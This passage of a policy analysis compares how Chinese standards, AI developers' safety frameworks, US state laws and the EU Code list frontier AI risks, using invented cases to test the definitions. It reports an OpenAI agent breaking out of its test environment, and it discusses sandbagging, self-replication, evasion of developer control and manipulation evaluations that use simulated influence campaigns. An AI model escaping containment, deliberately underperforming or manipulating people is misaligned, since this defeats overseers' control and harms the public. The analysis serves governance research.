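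AI agents may be next. A later issue of the digest reported that in July the Standardization Administration approved a plan for a compulsory national standard on the basic security of agent applications. Once in force, it would bind companies directly, unlike GB/T 45654. The approval only began the formal work, and such standards usually take more than a few months to write. At the end of July, a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised faster work on a general AI law.

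| Text | Legal status in late 2026 | Main dangers it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures (2023) | Compulsory | Illegal content, discrimination, violations of rights |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended, but the basis for a compulsory assessment | The 31 risks |
| Rules on human-like AI services (2026) | Compulsory | Harms from AI companions and similar services |
| Planned standard on agents | Will be compulsory once in force | Security of AI agents |
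| Governance Framework 3.0 (2026) | Guidance | A broad range, including autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control |
| Industry commitments (2025) | Voluntary | AI safety in general, including frontier risks |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework (2025) | Voluntary | Frontier risks |

No compulsory Chinese rule known by late 2026 requires a provider to measure how much its model would help someone make a weapon, or whether the model could escape human control.

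### How far the newer lists change practice

Observers disagree about whether the guidance will close this gap. Sheehan and Singer think that it could preview binding standards and that China is likely to turn guidance into rules much faster than the United States. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force within the year. Ten days after version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer also note that TC260 released that version at a domestic cybersecurity event a week before a UN meeting, which suggests that its main audience was Chinese.

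Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* is more sceptical. The CAC was in no hurry to make new binding law after issuing its rules on generative AI, and the newsletter suggests that yearly updates to the framework let the regulator keep its influence without new law. If so, a new entry in the framework is weak evidence that a new test will follow.

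Chinese experts tend to see more significance in the changes. Jiang quotes Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory, who called version 2.0 a "major leap" because it aimed to keep AI under human control as well as prevent particular harms. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar, is more modest in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), accepting that version 3.0 is not mandatory but expecting it to serve as a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise companies. If they do, a provider could face pressure to test for a danger before any law requires it, though this would be hard for outsiders to detect.

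The history of GB/T 45654 supports the sceptics. Regulators issued it in April 2025, seven months after version 1.0 had named weapons and loss of control as risks. The same committee was responsible for both documents, yet it left the list of 31 risks unchanged and dropped the only clause on frontier dangers. However, a draft of the standard already existed in May 2024, and the drafters may not have wanted to reopen the list so late.

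Events in 2026 give Sheehan and Singer's view more support, but mainly for dangers in ordinary consumer products, such as unlabelled content, AI companions and badly secured agents. Sheehan and Singer expected binding rules to remain chiefly a way to control political content. Even a stricter list might change little if companies don't fully comply. CSET, which translated GB/T 45654, doubts that regulators can enforce the standard's more demanding parts while Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

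Frontier risks would also fit poorly in the filing test, which applies to public services of every size. A small company with a travel chatbot would learn little from an expensive study of whether the chatbot helps people make pathogens. Regulators would first need a rule for identifying the most capable models. The framework's grading system could provide one because its grades depend partly on a model's level of intelligence, but version 2.0 left each sector's regulators to adapt the grades and decide what each grade requires.

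## The lists AI developers write for themselves

The leading American developers publish their own risk lists in safety frameworks. OpenAI and Anthropic now have two lists each, one in a voluntary policy and one in a document written to comply with the law, and the lists don't match. For example, Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but in its compliance document Anthropic grades models on how much they could help attackers.

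METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, proposed safety frameworks for AI developers in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with a framework. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. This is more plausible for the EU Code of Practice than for the Act, because the European Parliament adopted the Act only six months after Anthropic published its first framework.

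### Which domains each company lists

The best-known voluntary policies are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI has also written a *Frontier Governance Framework* for regulators, and Anthropic has written a Frontier Compliance Framework for them.

For some domains, a company sets risk tiers, usually called thresholds, and plans safeguards for models that reach them. It studies other domains without setting thresholds, often because it doesn't yet know how to measure the danger. A few published thresholds fall in between because the company calls them exploratory.

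| Developer | Document and version | Domains with thresholds | Domains studied, or with exploratory thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2, 15 April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Long-range autonomy; sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in tests); self-replication; undermining safeguards; nuclear and radiological |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May 2026 | Cyber offence; CBRN; AI self-improvement, as part of loss of control | The rest of loss of control; harmful manipulation, which has no tiers |
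| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development | Outside the policy: cybersecurity, autonomy, discrimination, child safety, election integrity |
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025, as summarised in July 2026 | Cyber offence; CBRN; sabotage and loss of control; harmful manipulation | None listed |
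| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | CBRN; cyber; AI research and misalignment | Harmful manipulation |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, version 1.1, 14 July 2025 | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | None listed |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, 20 August 2025 | Malicious use, including weapons and cyberattacks; loss of control | None listed |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | CBRN weapons; offensive cyber operations; advanced autonomy | None listed |
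| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, February 2025 | CBRN weapons; offensive cyber operations; automated AI research | None listed |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, with Concordia AI | Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, July 2025 | Cyber offence; biological and chemical; manipulation; uncontrolled AI research; deception; self-replication; collusion | None listed |

The entries for Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon describe 2025 documents. SB 53's requirement to publish a framework took effect in January 2026, so some of these companies may have newer versions. Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026. China's commercial developers are less well represented. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compared eight companies in November 2025 and named no framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

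All the developers in the table list cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons in at least one document. Their lists differ more on what a model might do on its own. Meta has no entry for this, Amazon lists only automated AI research, and Microsoft has a general entry on autonomy. No company has a threshold for discrimination or privacy.

Some companies also commit to doing more than others when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model that reaches the "High" level in biology or cybersecurity. At the "Critical" level, it requires safeguards even during development, and it promises to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. That promise became relevant on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical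 cyber capabilities in its Astra model.

Anthropic's early policies similarly committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has listed, for each threshold, the measures it plans to take itself and those it recommends for the whole industry but cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. This is a real problem, but the change means an entry on Anthropic's list now guarantees less than it did.

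Google DeepMind has two kinds of threshold. A "critical capability level" marks a risk of severe harm, and a "tracked capability level", new in April 2026, marks a risk of significant harm and brings a proportionate response. For CBRN, the two definitions differ in little more than the words "severe" and "significant". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI, welcomes the earlier warning but points out that the company doesn't explain what separates significant harm from severe harm.

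The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found that OpenAI's thresholds were mostly qualitative, with no clear link to particular tests or scores. The exception was the Critical level for AI research. One way a model can reach that level is by helping to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months.

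### OpenAI's test for a tracked category

OpenAI calls the domains with thresholds "tracked categories" and has the most explicit test for choosing them. According to OpenAI, a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable route from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
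- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- Net new: people could not bring about the same outcome, at the same scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once it begins.

For now, nuclear weapons fail this test. A nuclear explosion would be severe and instantaneous, and a model could plausibly help design parts of a weapon. But OpenAI can't fully measure that help, because of the same secrecy that limits the American testing centre. It's also doubtful that the risk is net new, because a builder would still need fissile material and specialised equipment, which a chatbot can't supply. OpenAI doesn't publish a verdict on each criterion, but these reasons fit its decision to make nuclear and radiological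 threats a "research category".

For risks in a research category, OpenAI works on threat models (similar to the Code's risk scenarios) and better tests. If it found that a model could meaningfully help someone build a nuclear weapon undetected, it would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government. OpenAI therefore still works on dangers it leaves off the tracked list, but it does not have to measure this nuclear capability every time it releases a major model, whereas it does have to measure biological capability.

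The test favours dangers that researchers already know how to measure. It also excludes harms that build up slowly. If years of relying on AI weakened people's critical thinking, the damage could be very large, but it would not be instantaneous or clearly impossible to remedy.

Other companies leave themselves more discretion over which risks they assess. Google DeepMind says it considers a wide range of risks and has picked the domains where early research suggests severe risks are most likely. It defines each critical level as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route. Anthropic puts its criteria in the risk reports it publishes every three to six months, so it can change the criteria without amending its policy. The companies also learn from each other. OpenAI acknowledges that it drew partly on Meta's framework for its five criteria.

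### Who can change a list

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the threat models and the evidence on research categories. It can recommend changes to the Preparedness Framework. Senior management approves or rejects the group's recommendations on safeguards, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

Lawyers have more influence over OpenAI's compliance document. The company's general counsel and chief compliance officer can propose updates, as can the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety and security teams, and senior executives. The legal department runs the process and decides which updates are required. Material changes go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of the company's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", which may not include a vote.

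Anthropic's procedure for changing its Responsible Scaling Policy is clearer. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them. The board must first consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust can't veto a change, but it has some indirect power because it elects board members. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed.

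Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year and may update its risk domains as a result. The "appropriate corporate governance bodies", which the company doesn't identify, then review the new version. The GovAI reviewer calls the governance section thin because it doesn't show who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. None of the three companies gives a regulator or an outside expert a vote on its list.

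### Two changes to the treatment of autonomy

In October 2024, Anthropic downgraded autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. Until then, a model with this ability would automatically have needed stronger safeguards. After the change, reaching the same level would only lead to more testing and faster preparation of those safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had set the original threshold partly to have one in place while it worked out what the threats were, and that it now believed replication at that level didn't justify the stronger safeguards.

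The same update added a threshold for AI research, because models that sped up their own development could outpace Anthropic's ability to assess new risks. Anthropic also thought the threshold might give early warning that AI could automate research in other fields.

Six months later OpenAI reached much the same arrangement in a different way. It split its "Model Autonomy" category into three, making AI self-improvement a tracked category and long-range autonomy and self-replication research categories. OpenAI said self-improvement posed a distinct, plausible and potentially irremediable risk and needed its own tests, but its threat models for the other two weren't mature enough.

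Both companies gave automated research more weight and self-replication less. They based this on how well they understood the threats and how much protection the threats called for, not on new evidence that models couldn't escape. In 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment, which makes the lower status of autonomy seem harder to justify. However, OpenAI had partly anticipated this kind of case in its framework. If a model has High capabilities in a tracked category and can also act for long periods without direction, the framework requires a report on safeguards against the model itself misbehaving.

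A company can also change what a domain covers by redefining its threshold. Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated research twice since the February 2026 rewrite. One way for a model to cross it is "dramatic acceleration", which requires AI progress to be both twice as fast as it would have been without AI's help and twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If progress would otherwise have fallen to half its old rate and AI tools brought it back up, the tools would have doubled the pace, but the model would not have crossed the threshold under the July 2026 wording.

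Anthropic reasons that in such a case the old trend might continue. This is consistent with the threshold's stated purpose, which is to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. But outsiders can't observe how fast research would have gone without AI, so the judgement depends heavily on the company's own estimates.

### How legal lists enter company documents

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template written for an imaginary developer. The August 2025 version draws mainly on the EU Code. Under it, the developer always selects the Code's four risks for assessment and may add others. The November version is also meant to satisfy California's SB 53, and it marks which passages come from which law. It describes the four risks in exactly the same words, but its Californian additions include a section on reporting risks from a developer's internal use of its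 models. METR warns that the template doesn't represent what it would recommend if there were no legal requirements to meet.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework serves both as its framework under California's SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework it needs under the EU Code. It uses the EU's term, "systemic risk", for the dangers covered by either law. The four risk domains come from the Code, and the minimum level of harm and the list of crimes come from SB 53. OpenAI puts these crimes under loss of control.

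Under these headings, OpenAI has mostly rearranged its existing thresholds to fit the legal list. The top two CBRN tiers repeat the High and Critical thresholds for biology and chemistry from its voluntary Preparedness Framework, and the top cyber tier repeats the Critical threshold for cybersecurity almost exactly. AI self-improvement, a separate domain in that framework, becomes part of loss of control.

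OpenAI had no existing threshold for harmful manipulation to reuse, since it had moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework in 2025. Its compliance document includes the risk but sets no tiers for it. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release deals with influence campaigns better than testing beforehand. This is a reasonable view of the safeguards, but the Code still requires tiers. The full framework that OpenAI must give the AI Office may contain more than the public summary.

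On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had outlined how its safety, security and transparency work fitted the Code. OpenAI's four legal domains had been public for two months by then.

Anthropic keeps its own definitions more separate from the legal ones. Its voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the plain sense, for risks such as a threat to humanity's existence or the destabilisation of global systems. When Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, chiefly for SB 53, it listed cyber offence, CBRN, sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, it had added harmful manipulation. The EU Code names manipulation but California's law doesn't, so the Code is the most likely reason for the addition. Neither company publishes a separate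 document for each jurisdiction.

Google DeepMind has kept a single framework and fitted the legal list into it. Three of the framework's domains have nearly the same names as risks in the Code, and its combined entry on AI research and misalignment covers much of the Code's loss-of-control risk. The company also identifies risks by considering its models' "capabilities, propensities, and affordances", the three headings under which the Code lists sources of risk.

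Anthropic defends having two documents by arguing that its policy should focus on the risks it considers most important, not cover every legal duty. The GovAI reviewer thinks the separation is unnecessary and tentatively welcomes Google's decision to use one document. A single document is easier for outsiders to check. When a developer has two, its voluntary list can be narrower than the legal one, as Anthropic's is on cyberattacks, or set a higher threshold, as OpenAI's does by counting only harms to thousands of people.

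Splitting the documents may also affect what regulators can enforce. OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework as the document SB 53 requires it to follow, but its promise to halt development at the Critical level appears only in the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI broke that promise, California's attorney general might struggle to show that the company had violated the designated framework, although a misleading public statement about catastrophic risk could still break the law.

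## The lists compared on the same cases

The table compares the EU Code, two state laws, the American and British testing institutes (CAISI and UK AISI) and China's standard for public generative AI services. "Compulsory" means that the text names the danger and requires a developer or institute to address it. "Possible" means that the text is broad enough to include the danger but doesn't require anyone to cover it. "Absent" means that the danger falls outside the text's scope or that officials have excluded it.

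| Domain | EU Code | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act | CAISSI | UK AISI | China's GB/T 45654 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory for biology and chemistry | Compulsory for biology and chemistry | Possible |
| Cyber offence | Compulsory | Compulsory if unsupervised | Compulsory if unsupervised | Compulsory | Compulsory | Possible |
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Possible | Possible | Absent |
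| Manipulation | Compulsory | Absent | Absent | Compulsory for adversaries' models | Possible | Possible |
| Discrimination | Possible | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Compulsory |
| Harmful content | Possible | Absent | Absent | Absent | Compulsory for child sexual abuse | Compulsory |
| Economic harm | Possible | Compulsory for unsupervised theft and extortion | Compulsory for unsupervised theft and extortion | Possible | Compulsory for fraud | Compulsory for commercial violations |

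In the two state columns, "compulsory" applies only to harm above the laws' threshold of 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

Some of the marks required judgement. NIST limits CAISSI's risk evaluations to capabilities that "may pose risks to national security", which excludes ordinary discrimination but could include an attack on the banking system. The British column follows what ministers have asked for. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the press release that excluded bias, also made AI-generated images of child sexual abuse a focus of the UK AI Security Institute's new criminal misuse team. The institute has chosen to work on two of its "possible" domains, loss of control and manipulation. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that success rates on the institute's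 self-replication tests rose from 5 percent to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025.

"Compulsory" also slightly overstates what the state laws require. METR (2026) reads SB 53 as requiring large developers to assess and mitigate the listed risks, but the act mostly requires them to publish a framework describing their approach and then follow it. METR argues that the Illinois law makes the assessments themselves compulsory because developers must publish summaries of them. California's act has a similar reporting rule, so the argument should apply there too. But both laws refer to the assessments that a developer's own framework calls for. If a framework never mentioned unsupervised theft, it is uncertain whether the attorney general could penalise the developer for not testing for it.

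### Published comparisons

The broadest published comparison of these laws is *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It covers nine frameworks up to June 2026: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU Code, the commitments AI companies made in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic. CSIS found that the frameworks largely agree that developers should write and publish a safety framework, assess risks and reduce them. They differ in which companies, models, risks and harms they cover, and the EU covers more models, risks and harms than any current state law.

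The table above supports that conclusion, but CSIS's summary obscures some of the conditions. CSIS says all the state bills cover cyberattacks, whereas METR's comparison of the EU rules with the three enacted state laws specifies "autonomous cyberattacks", which is closer to the statutes. CSIS also gives the American thresholds as 50 to 100 deaths "and" more than $1 billion in damage, but under SB 53 either is enough, and serious injuries count as well as deaths. Finally, CSIS groups large-scale manipulation with violations of rights as risks that the EU adds. Under the Code, a company must always assess manipulation but may decide that a risk to rights is not systemic.

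*New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says that the two states require identical frameworks. It overlooks that New York requires more detail.

Short paraphrases of the definition can seriously misstate it. In its comparison of SB 53 with the AI Act, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists "physical crimes committed by a human" among the risks covered. The statute covers conduct by a model that would be a crime if a human had committed it. Someone who relied on the paraphrase would think the law covered crimes committed by humans, which it leaves out.

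Neither CSIS nor METR includes China or the testing institutes, and neither works through examples. This section does both, using four invented cases. All four would probably fall outside the state laws, partly because each was chosen to be near the edge of a definition. If a model gave terrorists expert help in releasing a nerve agent on a crowded train, both state laws and the Code would cover it without much argument.

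| Case | Conduct listed in the state laws? | Harm large enough? | Single incident? | No meaningful human oversight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on hospitals | Yes, a cyberattack | Yes | Yes | No |
| Thefts from 1,000 firms | Yes, theft | Only if added together | Probably not | Yes |
| Election campaign | No | No | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Biased lending | No | Probably not | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |

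### Criminals attack hospitals

Suppose criminals direct a model through one attack on a hospital chain, approving each stage, and destroy $1.5 billion worth of equipment and data. The Code's entry on cyber offence clearly covers this because it includes attacks that humans direct. The state laws also name cyberattacks, and the damage is well above their threshold, but the case falls outside them only because humans supervised the model.

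A lawyer might instead rely on the definition's separate entry for a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", which has no condition about human oversight. The criminals probably had to trick the model into ignoring its safety training. The model obeyed its users but did what its developer had tried to prevent, and the word "or" means that evading the developer's control alone could be enough. This reading is possible but strained, because it was the criminals who got round the developer's controls. If every such trick counted as evasion by the model, the oversight condition in the cyber entry would exclude very little.

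The same attack would probably count if the criminals left the model to work alone. If the model worked alone but did only $900 million in damage and injured few people, the attack would be too small for the state laws, but the Code would still cover it. If $1 billion of the $1.5 billion were lost income from cancelled operations, the damage that counts could fall to $500 million, because lost income may not count as property.

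Even when an attack counts, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* expressly lets a large developer argue that another person is responsible for the harm, while California's act has no such clause. A developer in New York could therefore blame the criminals in court, but it would still have to address the risk in its framework, because the clause concerns responsibility for harm and doesn't change the definition.

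The testing institutes' descriptions of cyber risk do not depend on whether a human oversees the AI. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* defines cyber misuse as using AI to "support or conduct" malicious activity, which includes both helping a hacker and replacing one. The institute planned human uplift studies to measure how much AI helps less skilled hackers, a kind of supervised misuse that the state definition leaves out. CAISSI's mandate describes this area only as "cybersecurity". Under the Chinese standard, testers would judge only whether a chatbot's answer was acceptable, as they would for answers about weapons.

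### An agent steals from 1,000 firms

Suppose an AI agent, acting without human involvement, steals $2 million from each of 1,000 firms over several months. Theft is a listed crime, and the $2 billion total is twice the threshold in the state laws. But the laws count only the damage from a single incident, and each theft is a five-hundredth of the threshold.

The laws don't define "incident". A prosecutor could argue that one agent, following one plan, caused one long incident, but the removal of "scheme, or course of conduct" from California's bill weakens that argument. It would be much stronger if the agent had exploited a flaw in a payment service that all the firms used and emptied their accounts in one night. At $2 million each, 501 firms would then be enough to bring the loss above $1 billion.

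This also limits how much a developer could gain from the exclusion. An agent that can rob 1,000 firms one after another can probably rob many at once, so a developer that left the slow campaign out of its scenarios would still find it hard to justify not testing the agent's ability to steal.

New York may be able to settle the question sooner, because its regulator could perhaps issue a rule on when connected thefts form one incident. California relies on recommendations to its legislature for updating definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). A New York rule that simply restored "course of conduct" would be open to challenge, since the state's legislature chose narrower words.

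Under the Code, the result depends more on how the agent stole the money. If a user told it to hack into the firms' accounts, the case fits cyber offence, whose description includes "attack scaling" as one way a model can increase the damage. If the agent started stealing on its own, loss of control fits better. The developer must assess the risk in either case. But if the agent sent convincing fake invoices, it might not have carried out a cyberattack. The developer would then have to consider this as a possible risk to economic security, and could decide that it wasn't systemic.

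The two regimes also have different rules for reporting the thefts. Under the European Commission's chapter, a signatory must report serious harm to property within 15 days of learning that its model was involved, and may put several similar incidents in one report. In California, the developer does not have to report the thefts if each is a separate incident and nobody is hurt.

The British institute's agenda closely fits this case in its work on autonomous systems, which includes "systems taking harmful action without meaningful human oversight". This is almost the same condition as California's, but without a minimum loss or single-incident rule. The institute's early tests for criminal misuse would have been less useful here. By May 2025 they consisted of single written questions, such as how to embezzle money without alerting the auditors, and measured only whether a model gave a substantial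 answer. An agent might refuse to answer such a question and still be able to empty a bank account.

### A persuasion campaign targets an election

In the third case, a political group uses a model to hold millions of private conversations with voters, adapting its arguments to each person's fears and hiding who is behind the conversations. This fits the Code's entry on harmful manipulation, so every signatory has to assess it.

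The boundary is less clear for an honest campaign. The entry requires a "strategic distortion" of beliefs or behaviour. If a party openly used a chatbot that gave voters accurate reasons to support its tax policy, many of them might change their minds without anyone distorting their beliefs. Disclosure would help the party argue that the entry doesn't cover its chatbot, but the Code doesn't say disclosure is enough.

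The state laws do not cover this domain at all. Whatever its scale or oversight, the campaign would not be a catastrophic risk under either law, even if it changed the result of a national election. Persuading voters is neither a cyberattack nor one of the listed crimes, and a model that follows the group's instructions has not evaded its user's control. The campaign could qualify only through some further act, such as tricking supporters out of more than $1 billion in donations in what a court accepted as one incident.

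For CAISSI, it matters who made the model. Its mandate covers "malign foreign influence" arising from the use of adversaries' systems, so it would have a clear reason to examine a Chinese model used by the group. If a foreign government ran the same campaign with an American model, CAISSI could examine it only as another demonstrable risk to national security, which the mandate allows but does not specifically require.

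The British institute makes no such distinction, and its work on human influence includes influence that people don't notice. The Chinese standard requires tests for false and harmful information, but testers judge each answer separately, so a model could pass even if it wrote thousands of accurate messages, each chosen to frighten a particular voter.

### A model disadvantages borrowers

In the last case, hundreds of lenders use the same model to help assess loan applications, and it rates members of one ethnic group lower than other applicants with the same finances. The state laws don't cover this because they don't name discrimination or any similar conduct. The size of the harm wouldn't bring the case under these laws either. If lenders wrongly refused 100,000 people loans of $50,000 each, the refused credit would total $5 billion, but the applicants would not have lost property they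 already owned.

Neither testing institute is likely to check whether a lender's model approves some ethnic groups less often than others. The UK AI Security Institute's societal resilience team has identified financial services as a sector where AI agents could cause instability. That team might study what happens when many lenders depend on one model, but its published aims give it little reason to compare approval rates between ethnic groups.

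China's standard is the only one of the six texts that makes testing for discrimination compulsory, but it would probably miss this case too. It covers only services offered to the public, so it normally wouldn't apply to a tool used only by a bank's staff. This is less certain if the developer also sells public access to the model, because TC260 included programmable interfaces as well as chatbots. Even if the standard applied, testers would look for discriminatory statements in the model's answers. A polite, plausible refusal contains no such statement, and the bias would appear only when someone compared thousands of decisions.

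The Code comes closest to requiring an assessment, though it doesn't guarantee one. The case easily meets the condition that harm can spread through the value chain, because one model affects the customers of hundreds of lenders. But the developer could still rule out discrimination as a risk to assess if older models rated the same group just as badly. The AI Act also treats credit scoring as a high-risk use, so the maker of the lending software has separate duties, including some on the quality of its data.

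A developer that ruled out the risk might have to reconsider it after release. If its model caused a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, the developer would have to report the breach as a serious incident and consider it when next identifying risks. But the developer may never see the lenders' decisions, so the report would probably depend on a lender, a regulator or a rejected applicant noticing the pattern first.

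## Whether being listed changes what is tested

The EU Code names harmful manipulation and the American state laws don't, but this matters in practice only if companies test for manipulation because the Code names it. Officials may instead have simply listed the dangers that developers and testing institutes were already testing for.

The Code's four specified risks fit that explanation well. In December 2023, eleven months before the Code's first draft, OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, which tracked cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. These match the Code's four risks almost one for one, if autonomy stands in for loss of control. The British institute also chose its first areas for testing in 2023. A company that tests for cyber offence or biological weapons today would probably have done so without the Code, so its testing is very little evidence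 of the Code's influence.

Manipulation is a more informative case, because in 2025 OpenAI dropped it from its list just before the EU made it compulsory.

### Manipulation before and after the Code

OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework on 15 April 2025. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025), it would instead rely on its rules for how models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. None of these requires OpenAI to measure how persuasive a model is before releasing it. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now regard persuasion as a wider issue for society and regulators rather than a core risk category.

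After the final Code came out on 10 July 2025, Google DeepMind's list changed in the opposite direction from OpenAI's. The first version of its framework, published in May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research (Google DeepMind, 2024). On 22 September 2025, the company added a threshold for models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes situations.

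Google DeepMind (2025) attributed the new version of its framework to work with outside experts, lessons from earlier versions and evolving best practice. These reasons are too general to show whether the Code played a part. A company representative told Axios (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025) that Google had already developed new manipulation tests, some with human participants. Such studies take months to prepare, so the work probably began before July. But the Code's drafts had listed manipulation since November 2024, so Google could have begun the work in response to them.

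The evidence that the Code influenced testing is better for Anthropic. Its compliance framework did not list manipulation in December 2025 but did by July 2026. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a set of online notes, describes a test that Anthropic introduced with its Mythos Preview model in April. The test checks whether a model could help someone run an influence operation through "persuasion, deception, or personalized targeting". The Code's entry on manipulation uses the same three terms, which suggests that the test was designed with the Code in mind.

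xAI kept the same test but changed the heading it appeared under. In August 2025, its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reported the result of a word game under "Persuasiveness". In April 2026, its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) put the same game under "Harmful manipulation", the Code's term.

All four companies have signed the Code's safety chapter.

| Developer | Earlier position | Position in 2026 | How it assesses manipulation |
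|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tracked persuasion until April 2025 | Lists manipulation in its compliance framework, without tiers | Still developing a method; prefers monitoring after release |
| Google DeepMind | No manipulation threshold in 2024 | Exploratory threshold | Experiments with human participants |
| Anthropic | Not in its compliance framework in December 2025 | Two tiers in that framework | Simulated influence campaigns |
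| xAI | Word game, labelled "Persuasiveness" | Same game, labelled "Harmful manipulation" | The word game |

Few companies can serve as a comparison. Meta refused to sign, and its framework has no entry on manipulation. This is consistent with the Code having an effect, but Meta first published the framework in February 2025, five months before the final Code, so the omission may be unrelated. Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models for manipulation in July 2025 although the Code did not require it to, so some developers would probably have addressed manipulation without the Code.

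The Code seems to have led companies to add manipulation to their lists of risks, or to keep it there, but it has had much less effect on how they test for it.

### Four different answers to one entry

Anthropic has the most detailed public test. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the two tiers set by the company's compliance framework. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. A model reaches Tier 2 if it can run the whole deceptive campaign with less than 10 percent human oversight and can also build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over time without their noticing.

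To test this, Anthropic puts a version of the model with reduced safety training into simulated social media platforms. The model can create accounts, post and track its results over a several-week campaign, while the platforms ban some accounts and limit how fast it can act. It tries to lower turnout for a candidate in one scenario and to inflame divisions within a country in the other. Anthropic runs each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels and reports the median score at the hardest.

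Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, compared with 23.5 and 26 for Claude Opus 5, an earlier model. Mythos 5.1's scores were in the Tier 2 range, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive. The model scored so close to the maximum that the test could no longer separate models near the threshold, and the targets were users simulated by Claude.

Both reasons are fair. But Tier 2 depends partly on whether real people come to trust the model, so no score on this test could have shown conclusively that a model had reached it. A low score can reassure Anthropic, but a high one is inconclusive, and the Code requires a wider safety margin in such cases.

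Google DeepMind (2026) tests for manipulation with human participants, randomly assigning them to a group without AI, a group whose AI has no explicit instruction to manipulate them, or a group whose AI has that instruction. Researchers measure attitudes before and after, and also look for changes in behaviour. They found that how often a model used manipulative techniques did not reliably predict whether it succeeded, so a cheaper test that only counted those techniques could miss a model that manipulates people effectively. Results also differed between locations, so a company that tested only Americans would learn less about the likely effect on voters in Poland. Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro described both the manipulation threshold and its assessment as exploratory.

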